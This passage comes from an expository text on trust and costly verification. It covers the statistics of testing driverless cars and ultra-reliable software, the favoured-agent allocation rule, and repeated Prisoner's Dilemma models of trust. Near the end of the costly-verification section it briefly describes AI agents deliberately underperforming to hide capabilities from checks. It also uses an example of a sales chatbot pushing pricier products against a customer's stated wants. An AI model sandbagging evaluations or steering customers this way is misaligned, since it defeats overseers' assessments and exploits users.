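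She cannot say the same of other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. This method needs no mileage, so it covers every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show how often any of them crashes. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could use only Waymo's. For the other companies, an outsider may know the number of failures but not *n*.

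### Software that must almost never fail

Some safety requirements are much stricter than the human death rate on the roads. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their work in response to a demand that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the 3/*f* rule, showing this would require three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

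Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already drawn the general lesson, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that requirements of this kind are near or beyond the limits of what engineers can build and, more often, of what they can demonstrate. A program may well be that reliable even if no one can show it by testing.

A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. She should now give it a one-half probability of running another *t* hours without failing. Ten years without a failure therefore support only an even bet on ten more, far less confidence than anyone wants in an aircraft's flight controls.

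Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also writing in 1993, asked whether knowing a program's structure could reduce the testing needed. Assessors who treat the software as a black box, supplying inputs and checking outputs, need the billions of hours. The usual alternative was to have separate teams write several versions, so that the system could tolerate a failure in any one of them. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, independently of each other, both will fail together only once in ten billion. But programmers may make the same mistakes where the problem is hard. If only one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, joint failures are a hundred times as common as the independent calculation predicts. An assessor can rule out that small overlap only by testing for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures she set out to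 measure. Butler and Finelli concluded that both approaches require more testing than anyone could carry out.

Regulators have nonetheless approved such systems. *Design for validation* reports that Brian Perry, who headed avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

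According to this argument, testing cannot be the only source of confidence. An assessor who also has reason to think the design is sound starts with more grounds for confidence.

### What knowledge of the design is worth

RAND's calculation ignores what an assessor knows about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that this knowledge can greatly reduce the driving needed if the car's design gives strong reason to expect it to be safe. The standard way to include it is Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and then revises it using the test results. But few people could justify all of those probabilities, and a prior chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than the assessor realises.

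*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a partial prior belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain value. The method then uses the prior that fits this belief but leaves her least confident after the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the approach with new theorems and reported that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

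Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design alone, that a car is at least ten times as safe as human drivers, which means at most 0.109 deaths per 100 million miles. She wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are, at 1.09. In the least favourable prior that fits her belief, the good car is exactly ten times as safe and no better. The bad car is only a hair worse than human drivers, because a dreadful car would give itself away quickly. Her odds on the good car start at 9 to 1. After *n* hundred million miles without a death they are

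9 × *e*^(−0.109*n*) / *e*^(−1.09*n*) = 9 × *e*^(0.981*n*)

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which she reaches at *n* = 0.76, or 76 million miles. RAND's fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in three and a half years instead of twelve and a half. An assessor who could learn nothing from the design would have to drive another 200 million miles, which is a fair measure of how much testing opacity adds here.

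The number of miles saved depends heavily on the strength of the prior belief. An assessor who starts out 80% sure needs 159 million miles, and one who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million, slightly more than RAND's figure. One who starts out 95% sure needs no miles, so other people should ask what her confidence is based on.

The prior belief greatly reduces the miles needed while the car has killed no one, but a single death removes that advantage. The belief as stated allows that the good car might never kill anyone, in which case the death must have come from the bad one. The worst-case prior then leaves the assessor with no confidence in the car. To get any further, she must also rule out a perfect car. If she assumes that no car is more than 100 times as safe as human drivers, she needs about 500 million miles after one death, compared with 435 million with no prior belief.

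One source of prior confidence is formal proof, in which engineers show mathematically that a component meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A developer might prove that the braking controller never orders the car to accelerate while the sensors report an obstacle ahead. No road test could cover every such case. But the proof does not show that the sensors will report every obstacle, and much of the risk in a driverless car comes from obstacles they miss. If the proof raised an assessor's confidence from 80% to 90%, she would need 83 million fewer miles of driving, but she would have to judge whether the proven part matters enough to justify that increase. *Design for validation* recommends planning for assessment from the start, by building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

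A prior can also come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An outsider who bases her prior on this result needs fewer road miles, but she also has to check or trust Waymo's simulator and its choice of crashes.

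### When the test stops matching the use

All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Suppose an agent fails only on hard cases, which make up 1% of its tests and 10% of its real work. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure includes 30 hard cases, which show only that the agent fails on fewer than about one in ten of them. Its failure rate in real use could be nearly 1 in 100, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish, and adding more easy trials would hardly help.

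Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it doesn't show how the cars cope with motorways or blizzards. In May 2026, according to the news report on Phoenix, the company paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Waymo's *do time of day and day of week matter* also found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and four in the morning, so a taxi fleet that works late faces harder driving than the daily average. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) notes that this study and a companion paper on location have passed peer review. Adjusting for time and location can correct only for conditions that the cars have already met.

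Strictly speaking, each software update creates a new agent with no record. If Waymo had spread its 271 million miles evenly over ten versions, a version with no deaths would have been shown only to cause fewer than 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the national human rate. Waymo instead pools the data from all versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions and that most of the miles are recent anyway. The pooled data give a fair picture of the service so far, but they support a claim about the next version only if updates seldom make the cars worse. Waymo looks for evidence of that in separate tests before each release.

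Zhao, Robu and colleagues took 51 months of data on how often human safety drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars, and fitted models that engineers use to follow how a program's reliability grows as its developers fix faults. After checking and recalibrating the forecasts, they judged the models potentially valuable for planning tests. They were right to claim no more than that, because a trend in take-overs is only indirect evidence about crashes and can miss a new fault that appears too seldom to affect the trend.

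People who test AI models can run short of suitable trials in much the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls METR's estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where the strongest models begin to fail. If a set contained ten tasks of that length and a model completed them all, a tester could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 26% of such tasks. The tester would need 59 such tasks, all completed, to get that figure below 5%, and each would take a skilled person more than two working days.

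## Choosing among candidates whose ability is costly to check

Unlike a car being tested by a regulator, a job applicant often has a good idea of how well she would perform, so the truster can ask her. But if she wants the job, she has reason to exaggerate. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out how a truster should choose when asking candidates is free but checking their answers costs money. Their examples include a government deciding which town should get a new hospital and a funding agency with one grant to award.

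*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced the idea of paying to verify what only the other side knows. Townsend used it to help explain why so many loans are simple debts, with repayments that do not vary with the borrower's fortunes. A lender who is owed a fixed sum needs to inspect the borrower's books only if the borrower fails to pay. Models in Townsend's tradition usually have one agent to check and allow payments. The model by Ben-Porath and his co-authors has several candidates and no payments, so the truster cannot auction the job or pay people to be honest. An auction might not help her anyway, because the town that would pay most for a hospital is not always the one that needs it most.

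### The favoured-agent rule

Suppose a publisher has one novel to give to a translator, at a fixed fee, and two translators want it. Each knows what their translation would be worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. She considers the two values independent, and thinks each is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Tom has translated novels before, and she can pay a reader 0.02 to assess those translations. Ines has spent her career translating confidential legal papers, so the publisher would have to pay 0.08 for a long sample. Either check would reveal the exact value of that translator's work to her.

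If the publisher believed the higher claim, both translators would claim 1. She could check whoever claimed more and reject a liar, so that an honest translator would not lose to a dishonest one, but she would then pay for a check every time, even when the claimed ability was worth less to her than the check cost. She can save money by choosing in advance a default translator, who gets the book unless the other makes a strong claim. When the other doesn't, she has no need to check the default translator, because nothing that translator says affects the result.

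The best rule develops this idea. Call a candidate's claimed value minus the price of checking it the *net claim*. The truster names one favoured candidate and a threshold, and then proceeds as follows:

- If no other candidate's net claim is above the threshold, the favoured candidate gets the job unchecked.
- If another candidate's net claim is above it, the truster checks whoever has the highest net claim, who may be the favoured candidate, and appoints that person if the claim is true.

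Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average, even one with several rounds of claims and checks. Here the best version favours Ines and has a threshold of 0.32, so Tom has to claim more than 0.34 to put her appointment in doubt.

Neither translator can gain by lying. If Tom's work would be worth 0.25 and he says so, Ines gets the book. If he claims 0.90 instead, either Ines has the higher net claim and still gets the book, or the publisher checks him and discovers the lie. If his work would be worth 0.70, he wins with an honest claim whenever Ines's net claim is below 0.68. When hers is higher, he can beat it only by exaggerating, and the publisher would then check him. Understating his value can't help him and could lose him the book.

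If Tom claims 0.34 or less, Ines gets the book whatever she says. If he claims more, she can win only by having the highest net claim, and the publisher then checks it. She still does best by being honest if she learns Tom's claim before making her own. Economists call this property *ex post incentive compatibility*. The publisher therefore doesn't have to keep the claims secret or guess what the translators think of each other.

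### Setting the threshold

Suppose Tom's net claim is *v*. If the publisher gives Ines the book unchecked, she gets Ines's average value, E[*t*]. If she asks Ines for a claim and then checks and appoints whoever has the higher net claim, she gets E[max(*t* − *k*, *v*)] on average, where *k* is the price of checking Ines. The threshold is the *v* at which the two are equal. Writing *t*\* for *v* + *k*, this condition becomes

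E[max(*t*, *t*\*)] = E[*t*] + *k*

With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the left side is (1 + *t*\*²)/2 and E[*t*] is 1/2, so *t*\* = √(2*k*). For Ines, *k* = 0.08 gives a *t*\* of 0.40 and a threshold, *t*\* − *k*, of 0.32. For Tom, *k* = 0.02 gives a *t*\* of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.18. The truster should favour the candidate with the highest threshold, which is Ines, who costs more to check.

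The table compares this rule with some alternatives. If the publisher could learn both values for free, she would get 0.667 on average.

| Publisher's rule | Average value of the translation | Average spending on checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random, never check | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher net claim | 0.665 | 0.047 | 0.618 |
| Favour Tom, threshold 0.18 | 0.662 | 0.040 | 0.622 |
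| Favour Ines, threshold 0.32 | 0.659 | 0.024 | 0.635 |

Favouring Ines gives slightly worse translations than favouring Tom. For example, if Tom is worth 0.33 and Ines only 0.10, Ines gets the book and the publisher never finds out that Tom was worth more. But the publisher checks Ines only 18% of the time, compared with 42% when favouring Tom, and this saves more on checking than it loses in translation quality.

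Asking also helps when there is only one candidate. Suppose Tom has withdrawn and the publisher could reprint an old translation worth 0.40. Under the one-shot decision rule, she would pay for a check whatever it revealed and average 0.50, the same as hiring Ines unchecked. If she asks first and checks only claims above 0.48, she averages 0.535. Ines has nothing to gain from overstating her value, so the publisher doesn't pay to discover that she isn't good enough. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat leaving a job unfilled as an extra candidate who costs nothing to check. That candidate is favoured here because 0.40 is higher than Ines's 0.32.

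### When it pays to be hard to check

Ines benefits from being opaque. She gets the book 52% of the time as the favoured candidate, compared with 42% if the publisher favoured Tom. About a third of the time she gets it without being checked, which never happens to Tom, even though the publisher had the same opinion of both translators before they made their claims.

Tom therefore has a reason to make himself harder to assess. If he could raise the price of checking him from 0.02 to 0.10, perhaps by refusing to say which novels he had translated, the publisher would favour him instead. His chance of getting the book would rise from 48% to 58%, and the publisher's average result would fall from 0.635 to 0.605. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out this incentive and say that a truster may do better to modify the rule when candidates can influence the price. Whether the favoured candidate gains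 from becoming even more expensive to check depends on how the values are distributed. If they are evenly spread, Ines's chance would stay at 52% if she raised her price.

Opacity often makes a candidate more costly to check, but it also often leaves the truster less certain about her, and under this rule uncertainty makes a candidate less likely to be favoured. Suppose the publisher already knows from Tom's published novels that his value lies between 0.25 and 0.75. His average is still 0.50, but his *t*\* − *k* rises from 0.18 to 0.37, so she should now favour him. The cost of checking Ines would have to exceed about 0.12 to make her the favourite again. A high checking cost therefore benefits an opaque candidate only if the truster isn't also much less certain about her than about her rivals.

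Some candidates cost too much to be worth checking whatever they claim, so they can get the job only on their average value. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, one such candidate has an average value of 1, while her rival's value lies between 0.99 and 1.99 and costs almost nothing to check. The first candidate is the favoured candidate, with a threshold of 1, but she gets the job only slightly more than 1% of the time.

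### Keeping the promise to check

The rule depends on the truster keeping her word. Once the publisher believes that both translators are honest, she learns nothing from a check and may be tempted to skip it to save the 0.02. But if Tom expects her to skip it, he will claim 1. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) identifies the same requirement in a related model, where the truster must commit to checking even though she will never catch anyone lying. A truster who cannot commit has to keep candidates unsure whether she will check.

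She also has to resist the temptation to skip the check. If Ines claims 0.45 and Tom claims 0.40, their net claims are 0.37 and 0.38, so under the rule the publisher should check Tom and appoint him, even though by then she believes that Ines is worth more and could hire her without paying for any check. If she did, Ines would have a reason to exaggerate next time.

Ben-Porath and colleagues think that many organisations already do something similar. A manager often has a default unit for a new project and looks into another unit's qualifications only if that unit makes a strong case. But a government that openly favoured one town for its hospital might face pressure from all the others. It may prefer to treat the towns alike to show that it is not biased, even though this costs more.

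### Imperfect checks and limited penalties

The publisher's checks always reveal the truth. If they were very slightly unreliable, a rule close to the favoured-agent rule would still be close to the best. If they were worthless, the publisher should hire whoever has the highest average value. Ben-Porath and colleagues leave open the wide range of cases in between, which probably includes many checks on opaque agents. They do cover checks that are accurate about only some of what a candidate knows. If a sample reveals Ines's command of the language but nothing about her ear for dialogue, the publisher should judge her on her command of the language and assume she has the ear for dialogue that usually goes with it.

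A liar who is caught in this model loses only the job. If the publisher could also impose a fine as large as the job is worth to the translator, she would need to do only half the checks, because a liar would be as likely to pay the fine as to get the job. Checking Ines would effectively cost 0.04, and the threshold would fall from 0.32 to 0.24. This assumes that the job is worth the same to every candidate. A candidate she could not fine would still cost more to check, and so would be more likely to be the favourite.

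Penalties can also be too weak. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a truster who learns the winner's true value for free after the appointment but can take back only part of what the job was worth to a liar. An employer can dismiss an incompetent new hire, for instance, but the hire keeps the salary already paid. Suppose dismissal takes away three quarters of the job's worth. If weak candidates never got the job by being honest, they would all lie, since keeping a quarter of its worth is better than getting nothing. To keep them honest, the employer has to give them at least a quarter of the chance she gives the strongest candidates.

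When there are enough candidates, the employer's best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a certain bar, add a random selection of the rest, and pick one person from the list at random. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bar is at two thirds. With three candidates, each one above the bar then has a two-in-three chance of the job, and each one below it has a one-in-six chance. A weak candidate who lied would get the job two times in three but keep only a quarter of its worth, so on average lying would yield one sixth of the job's worth, the same as telling the truth. The employer gets 0.667 on average, whether there are three candidates or three hundred. With perfect information, she could expect 0.75 from three and nearly 1 from three hundred.

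Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that excluding some candidates at random can be part of an optimal rule. They mention anecdotes from job-search forums about personnel departments that throw away every fifth application. When there are too few candidates for a shortlist to work, the employer should choose the candidate who makes the highest claim, but set upper and lower limits on claims. The favoured-agent rule can refuse weak candidates outright because a liar whom the truster checks gets nothing.

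A shortage of checks can have the same effect as a shortage of punishment. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024), the truster has several identical permits to award but cannot check that many candidates. She awards some permits on merit and the rest by lottery, so that a weak candidate has as good a chance if he tells the truth as if he lies. Unlike under the favoured-agent rule, a candidate who already knows the others' claims may still lie.

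In Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, the truster wants to grade everyone accurately instead of choosing one person. Their example is a teacher whose students mark their own home exams. She can make some of them retake the exam under supervision. She wants honesty to be every student's best policy, and she must never mark down an honest student. The best rules have a cut-off, say 0.50. Anyone who claims 0.50 or less gets 0.50 without a check. The teacher checks a higher claim *t* with probability (*t* − 0.50)/*t* and gives a liar zero. A weak student who claims 0.80 has a 37.5% chance of being checked, so he averages 0.50, the same grade he would get by being honest.

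If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher checks about 15% of the students and gives grades that are 0.125 too high on average. No other rule that meets her conditions can reduce the overgrading without more checks. If she could mark liars down to −1, she would need to check only about 7%. To predict these figures, the teacher needs to know how ability is distributed, but the rule keeps students honest whatever the distribution. Ben-Porath's publisher, by contrast, has to know the distributions to choose the right favourite and threshold.

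The problem becomes much harder when a student's score on the retake depends partly on luck, because an honest student who has a bad day looks like a liar. For this case, Meir and colleagues use *proper scoring rules*, formulas that give a person the best average result when she reports what she really expects. The resulting rules keep students honest and balance accuracy well against the number of checks, but they may not be the best possible.

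### Candidates who don't know or won't say

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, a check reveals only what the candidate knows about her own value. If Ines has no idea how well she would translate a novel, questioning her or reading her files will not help the publisher find out. The publisher should then value her at her average of 0.50 and replace her with Tom only if his net claim is higher. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) derives a rule that protects the truster however much or little the candidates know about themselves. The rule resembles the favoured-agent rule, but its threshold is the candidate's average value, however much effort a check takes. For Ines, the threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.50. A sample translation that measured her ability directly would tell the publisher more than Ines knows, but the model does not cover that case.

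Every candidate in these models also wants the job, so the truster only has to guard against exaggeration. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers AI agents that can hide a capability they have but cannot necessarily fake one they lack. An agent might hide a capability by underperforming on purpose. The favoured-agent rule does not protect against this, because the truster never checks a rival whose net claim is below the threshold. Even if she checked low claims, the agent could deliberately do badly in the check.

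## A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which looking costs something

Ben-Porath's publisher hires one translator once. A truster who deals with the same agent every week must also worry that the agent may behave well only until she stops checking. Han and colleagues modelled this problem in 2021, and Perret and colleagues extended the model to other kinds of interaction and to agents that make mistakes. Both groups follow Luhmann and Taddeo in treating trust as reduced checking, and study when players who trust in this way do better than players who always check or never do.

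### The game and its five strategies

Suppose a beekeeper and an olive grower swap a crate of honey for a crate of oil every week. Each can send the pure product or a cheap blend. The pure product costs the sender 1 more than the blend and is worth 2 more to whoever receives it. Compared with a week in which both send blends, each trader gains 1 if both are honest. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. In any single week each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both cheat than when neither does. Game theorists call this a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and they call the honest move *cooperation* and the dishonest one *defection*.

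Traders who expect to meet again can base their honesty this week on their partner's honesty last week. A player who uses *tit-for-tat*, which won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies her partner's previous move. Most models let her see that move for free. But the olive grower can't copy the beekeeper's last move without a laboratory test to find out whether the honey was pure. Han and colleagues therefore make a tit-for-tat player pay the cost of a check, *k*, in every round.

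They add two strategies of their own. A *trust-based cooperator* starts by playing tit-for-tat and checking every round. Once she has seen a threshold of θ more cooperative moves than defections, she cooperates every round and checks only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, she goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. A *trust-based defector* cooperates until he reaches the same threshold and then defects for good. He is an exploiter who cooperates early on only to make his partner stop checking. The remaining two strategies are to always cooperate and to always defect, and players who use them never check.

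### What each strategy earns

In the standard case a check costs 0.25, trust begins after three good rounds, and a trusting player checks one round in four. The game lasts 50 rounds on average. The payoff formulas then give these earnings per round for the player named on the left:

| Player | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner is a trust-based cooperator | Partner is an exploiter |
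|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Always defects | 2.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Trust-based cooperator | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Exploiter | 1.93 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, but each pays for 50 checks, which takes a quarter of the gain. Two trust-based cooperators also cooperate throughout. Each pays for three checks at the start and for a quarter of the remaining 47, or 14.75 in all, so each earns

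1 − 0.25 × 14.75 / 50 = 0.93

An exploiter who meets a trust-based cooperator gets through three honest rounds and then cheats until she catches him. The expected number of rounds in which he cheats her is

[1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁷] / *p*

which is almost exactly 4 when *p* is 0.25. He earns 2 in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards. Over the whole game this comes to 0.21 a round, far less than the 0.93 he would have earned by staying honest.

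The four bad crates cost his victim 4, but she then returns to tit-for-tat and spends another 10.75 testing his crates in the other 43 rounds, although he will never send a good one again. A trader who gave up on him would avoid the cost of those tests. Han and colleagues mention this unforgiving strategy, called *grim*, but neither paper includes it, so both probably overstate the damage that exploiters do.

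### How strategies spread

The players in these models do not work out which strategy is best. They imitate. In a population of 100, each player's success is her average payoff against everyone else. From time to time one player compares her success with that of another, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the other player's payoff minus her own and β measures how strongly players respond to it. At the standard β of 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more than she does 52.5% of the time, and someone who earns 1 less 47.5% of the time.

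This bias is slight, but it adds up over many comparisons. If one trust-based cooperator joins 99 tit-for-tat players, her strategy has a 2.1% chance of eventually replacing theirs, compared with 1% if the two strategies were equally good. A tit-for-tat player who joins 99 trust-based cooperators has only a 0.4% chance. New strategies appear so rarely in the model that the population settles on a single strategy before the next one arrives. The papers therefore measure a strategy's success by the share of time for which the whole population uses it.

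No cooperative strategy holds the population forever. Among trust-based cooperators, every check finds that the partner cooperated, so a newcomer who always cooperates and never checks earns 1.00 while the others earn 0.93. The newcomer's strategy has a 1.4% chance of taking over. If it does, nobody checks any more, and a single defector then has a nearly 10% chance of taking over. Tit-for-tat populations are more vulnerable to this sequence because the newcomer saves 0.25 a round by not checking and has a 2.7% chance of taking over. Trust protects cooperation partly by reducing what players lose to checking, which makes those who still check harder to replace.

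### What a higher price does

Solving the model at four prices, with everything else at its standard value, gives roughly these shares of time:

| Price of a check | Tit-for-tat | Trust-based cooperation | Always cooperate | Exploiters | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 43% | 4% | 13% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 40% | 5% | 17% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 22% | 3% | 15% | 58% |

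These figures fit the pattern Han and colleagues report. Trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy until the cost of checking reaches about 0.3. Tit-for-tat declines steeply as that cost rises, and constant defection becomes the most common strategy when it is high.

Expensive checks favour defectors because players who check waste money on partners who always cheat, and can recover it only by meeting one another often enough. If everyone else in a population of 100 always defects, it takes four tit-for-tat players to earn more than the defectors when checks are free, 29 when a check costs 0.25 and 54 when it costs 0.50. It takes 25 trust-based cooperators at a cost of 0.25 and 40 at 0.50. When a check costs 1, tit-for-tat players earn nothing even from each other, so they can't out-earn the defectors however many there are, but 61 trust-based cooperators can.

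The two trust-based strategies make cooperation much more common. When looking costs 0.25, cooperative strategies hold the population about 57% of the time, compared with 33% without the trust-based strategies. Han and colleagues point out that this comparison, if anything, understates the effect of trust. If players copied each other at random, cooperative strategies would hold the population two thirds of the time in the model without the trust-based strategies, but only three fifths of the time in the full model.

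### How often a truster should still check

An exploiter's earnings depend heavily on *p*. If trust-based cooperators check one round in 25 (*p* = 0.04) instead of one in four, he cheats for about 21 rounds before anyone catches him and earns 0.90 a round. Two trust-based cooperators who check at this rate earn 0.98 each from one another, so a lone exploiter among them still does slightly worse than they do. But when 11 of the 100 players are exploiters, exploiting earns more than trusting, whereas with *p* at 0.25 it takes 71.

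When *p* falls below about 0.035, even a lone exploiter earns more than the trusters around him. This minimum stays almost the same if a check costs four times as much, because it depends mainly on how much the exploiter can gain and how many rounds of honest trade he gives up. A truster whose checks become more expensive therefore cannot keep reducing them without eventually losing her protection.

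Han and colleagues find that trust-based cooperation does best at an intermediate *p* whenever checks cost anything, because checking too often wastes money and checking too rarely lets exploiters profit. If trust-based cooperators are careless, the most common strategy is tit-for-tat when checks are cheap, exploitation when they are moderately priced, and constant defection when they are expensive.

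When checking reduces payoffs only slightly and *p* is low, careless trust can also leave a population less cooperative than it would have been with no trust at all. Tit-for-tat players would have sustained cooperation with little loss, so trust saves almost nothing, while careless trusters let exploiters survive. This is an exception to the first paper's general finding that trust raises cooperation over a wide range of conditions, most of which were tested with *p* at 0.25.

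Both papers fix θ and *p* in advance and give every trust-based cooperator the same values. A real truster could start with a high *p* and lower it slowly, or check more when she has more to lose. The models also let exploiters know exactly when trust begins. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trusters, since a real exploiter might have to spend money studying his customers to find out. They suggest that trusters avoid revealing the information he would need. Their results hold when trust begins after five or ten good rounds instead of three.

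### Stakes and the length of the relationship

Han and colleagues vary the stakes by multiplying all four payoffs by the same factor while keeping the cost of a check fixed. In short games, which average 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy over a wide middle range of stakes. At a tenth of the usual stakes, constant defection wins, because two trust-based cooperators earn 0.10 a round from mutual cooperation and lose 0.09 of it to checks. At a thousand times the usual stakes, exploiters are by far the most common. Han and colleagues attribute this to a single successful betrayal being worth so much that a short relationship cannot make up for it. In games of 50 or 100 rounds, trust-based cooperation is more common and survives at higher stakes. They conclude that trust suits dealings of intermediate importance that the parties repeat many times.

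This conclusion is convincing about length, since a longer relationship gives an exploiter more to lose and spreads the cost of the initial checks over more rounds. It is less convincing about very high stakes. At a thousand times the usual stakes, an honest week is worth 1,000 to each trader and a test still costs 0.25. Nobody in that position would skip three tests out of four, but trust-based cooperators in the model do because *p* is fixed.

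High stakes also change how the imitation rule works, because players respond to the absolute size of a payoff gap. Multiplying the stakes by a thousand turns a slight tendency to copy successful players into near certainty. In a 20-round game, a lone tit-for-tat player among exploiters averages about 100 a round, while the exploiters average about 150 a round with each other because of their three honest rounds. Her strategy could still spread by luck at ordinary stakes, but at these stakes it almost never will, so the exploiters stay.

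### Dealings with less temptation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an especially hard setting for cooperation. Perret and colleagues fix the payoff for joint cooperation at 1 and for joint defection at 0, and vary the payoffs a defector and a cooperator get when they meet. This produces two other well-known games.

- In a *Snowdrift* game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay there all night.
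- In a *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together. Neither has any reason to desert a partner who is sure to stay, but a hunter whose partner deserts him goes home with less than if he had deserted too.

Trust-based cooperation is common in all three games, but it increases overall cooperation substantially only where the temptation to defect is high, which is mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, players need tit-for-tat or a similar strategy to get cooperation started, but once most of them cooperate, those who never check do well because nobody gains by exploiting them. Many players in such a population trust, but there would be nearly as much cooperation if they did not. This supports the paper's argument for measuring trust separately from cooperation.

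It also matters for Han and colleagues' main example, a sales chatbot and its customer. In their description, the chatbot cooperates when it recommends products that fit what the customer has said she wants, and defects when it pushes more expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it and defects by asking for a human adviser. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Here only the seller does, because a customer gains nothing by abandoning a chatbot that gives her good advice. Perret and colleagues note that the trust game used in economics experiments has this one-sided form, but they study only games in which both players have the same payoffs. Neither paper's figures therefore apply directly to a customer deciding how closely to watch a seller's software.

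### Mistakes, the nearest thing to incompetence

In the original model, every player can cooperate whenever he chooses to. A bad crate therefore always means a dishonest trader, and a check shows only whether a trader is willing to cooperate, not whether he is competent. Perret and colleagues come closer to modelling incompetence by letting players make mistakes. With some probability, corresponding to the failure rate *f*, a player does the opposite of what his strategy prescribes, such as sending a blend when he meant to send pure honey.

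Mistakes are very damaging to tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and cooperation may not recover for many rounds. A trust-based cooperator who is not looking in that round does not learn of the mistake and keeps cooperating. If each player defects by accident in 2% of rounds, two tit-for-tat players have a 13% chance of getting through 50 rounds without either seeing a mistake. For two trust-based cooperators with the standard θ and *p*, the chance is about 55%.

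As the error rate rises, trust-based cooperation becomes less common and constant defection becomes more common, though a considerable share of players still trust even at 5%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, trust increases cooperation most when players make errors in 2% to 3% of rounds. In the Stag Hunt, trust increases cooperation only when players make errors. Perret and colleagues find that trust remains beneficial in all three games at error rates up to 10%. Checking less often, with *p* at 0.04 instead of 0.25, increases cooperation further in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduces it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiters benefit from it.

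The harm in these results comes from how tit-for-tat players respond to the failures they see, so the results do not show that a truster is better off ignorant of an agent's failures. A player who looked every time and forgave an occasional bad crate would also avoid the spiral of retaliation, although the checks would still lower her payoff. Han and colleagues name a forgiving version of tit-for-tat among the strategies that would matter if players made errors. Perret and colleagues do not include it in their comparison, so some of the benefit they attribute to trust may come from forgiveness.

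Mistakes are also a poor proxy for incompetence, because every player has the same failure rate. A motorist checks a mechanic to find out whether he is competent, but in this model no player is more competent than another. A trust-based cooperator who catches a mistake wrongly treats her partner as an exploiter. In both papers, once a player loses trust in a partner, it never returns. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that letting players rebuild trust could increase cooperation over the long run. It could also give exploiters a second chance, though they would have to behave well for a long time to earn it.

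### Why anyone would pay to look

Trust-based cooperators check because checking is part of their strategy. Economists who assume that players choose whatever is best for them have to explain why anyone would check. If the olive grower is certain that the beekeeper sends pure honey, she learns nothing useful from a test, so she will not pay for one. But if the beekeeper knows that she never tests, he will cheat. The same difficulty arises in the imitation model, where players who cooperate without looking slowly replace those who check.

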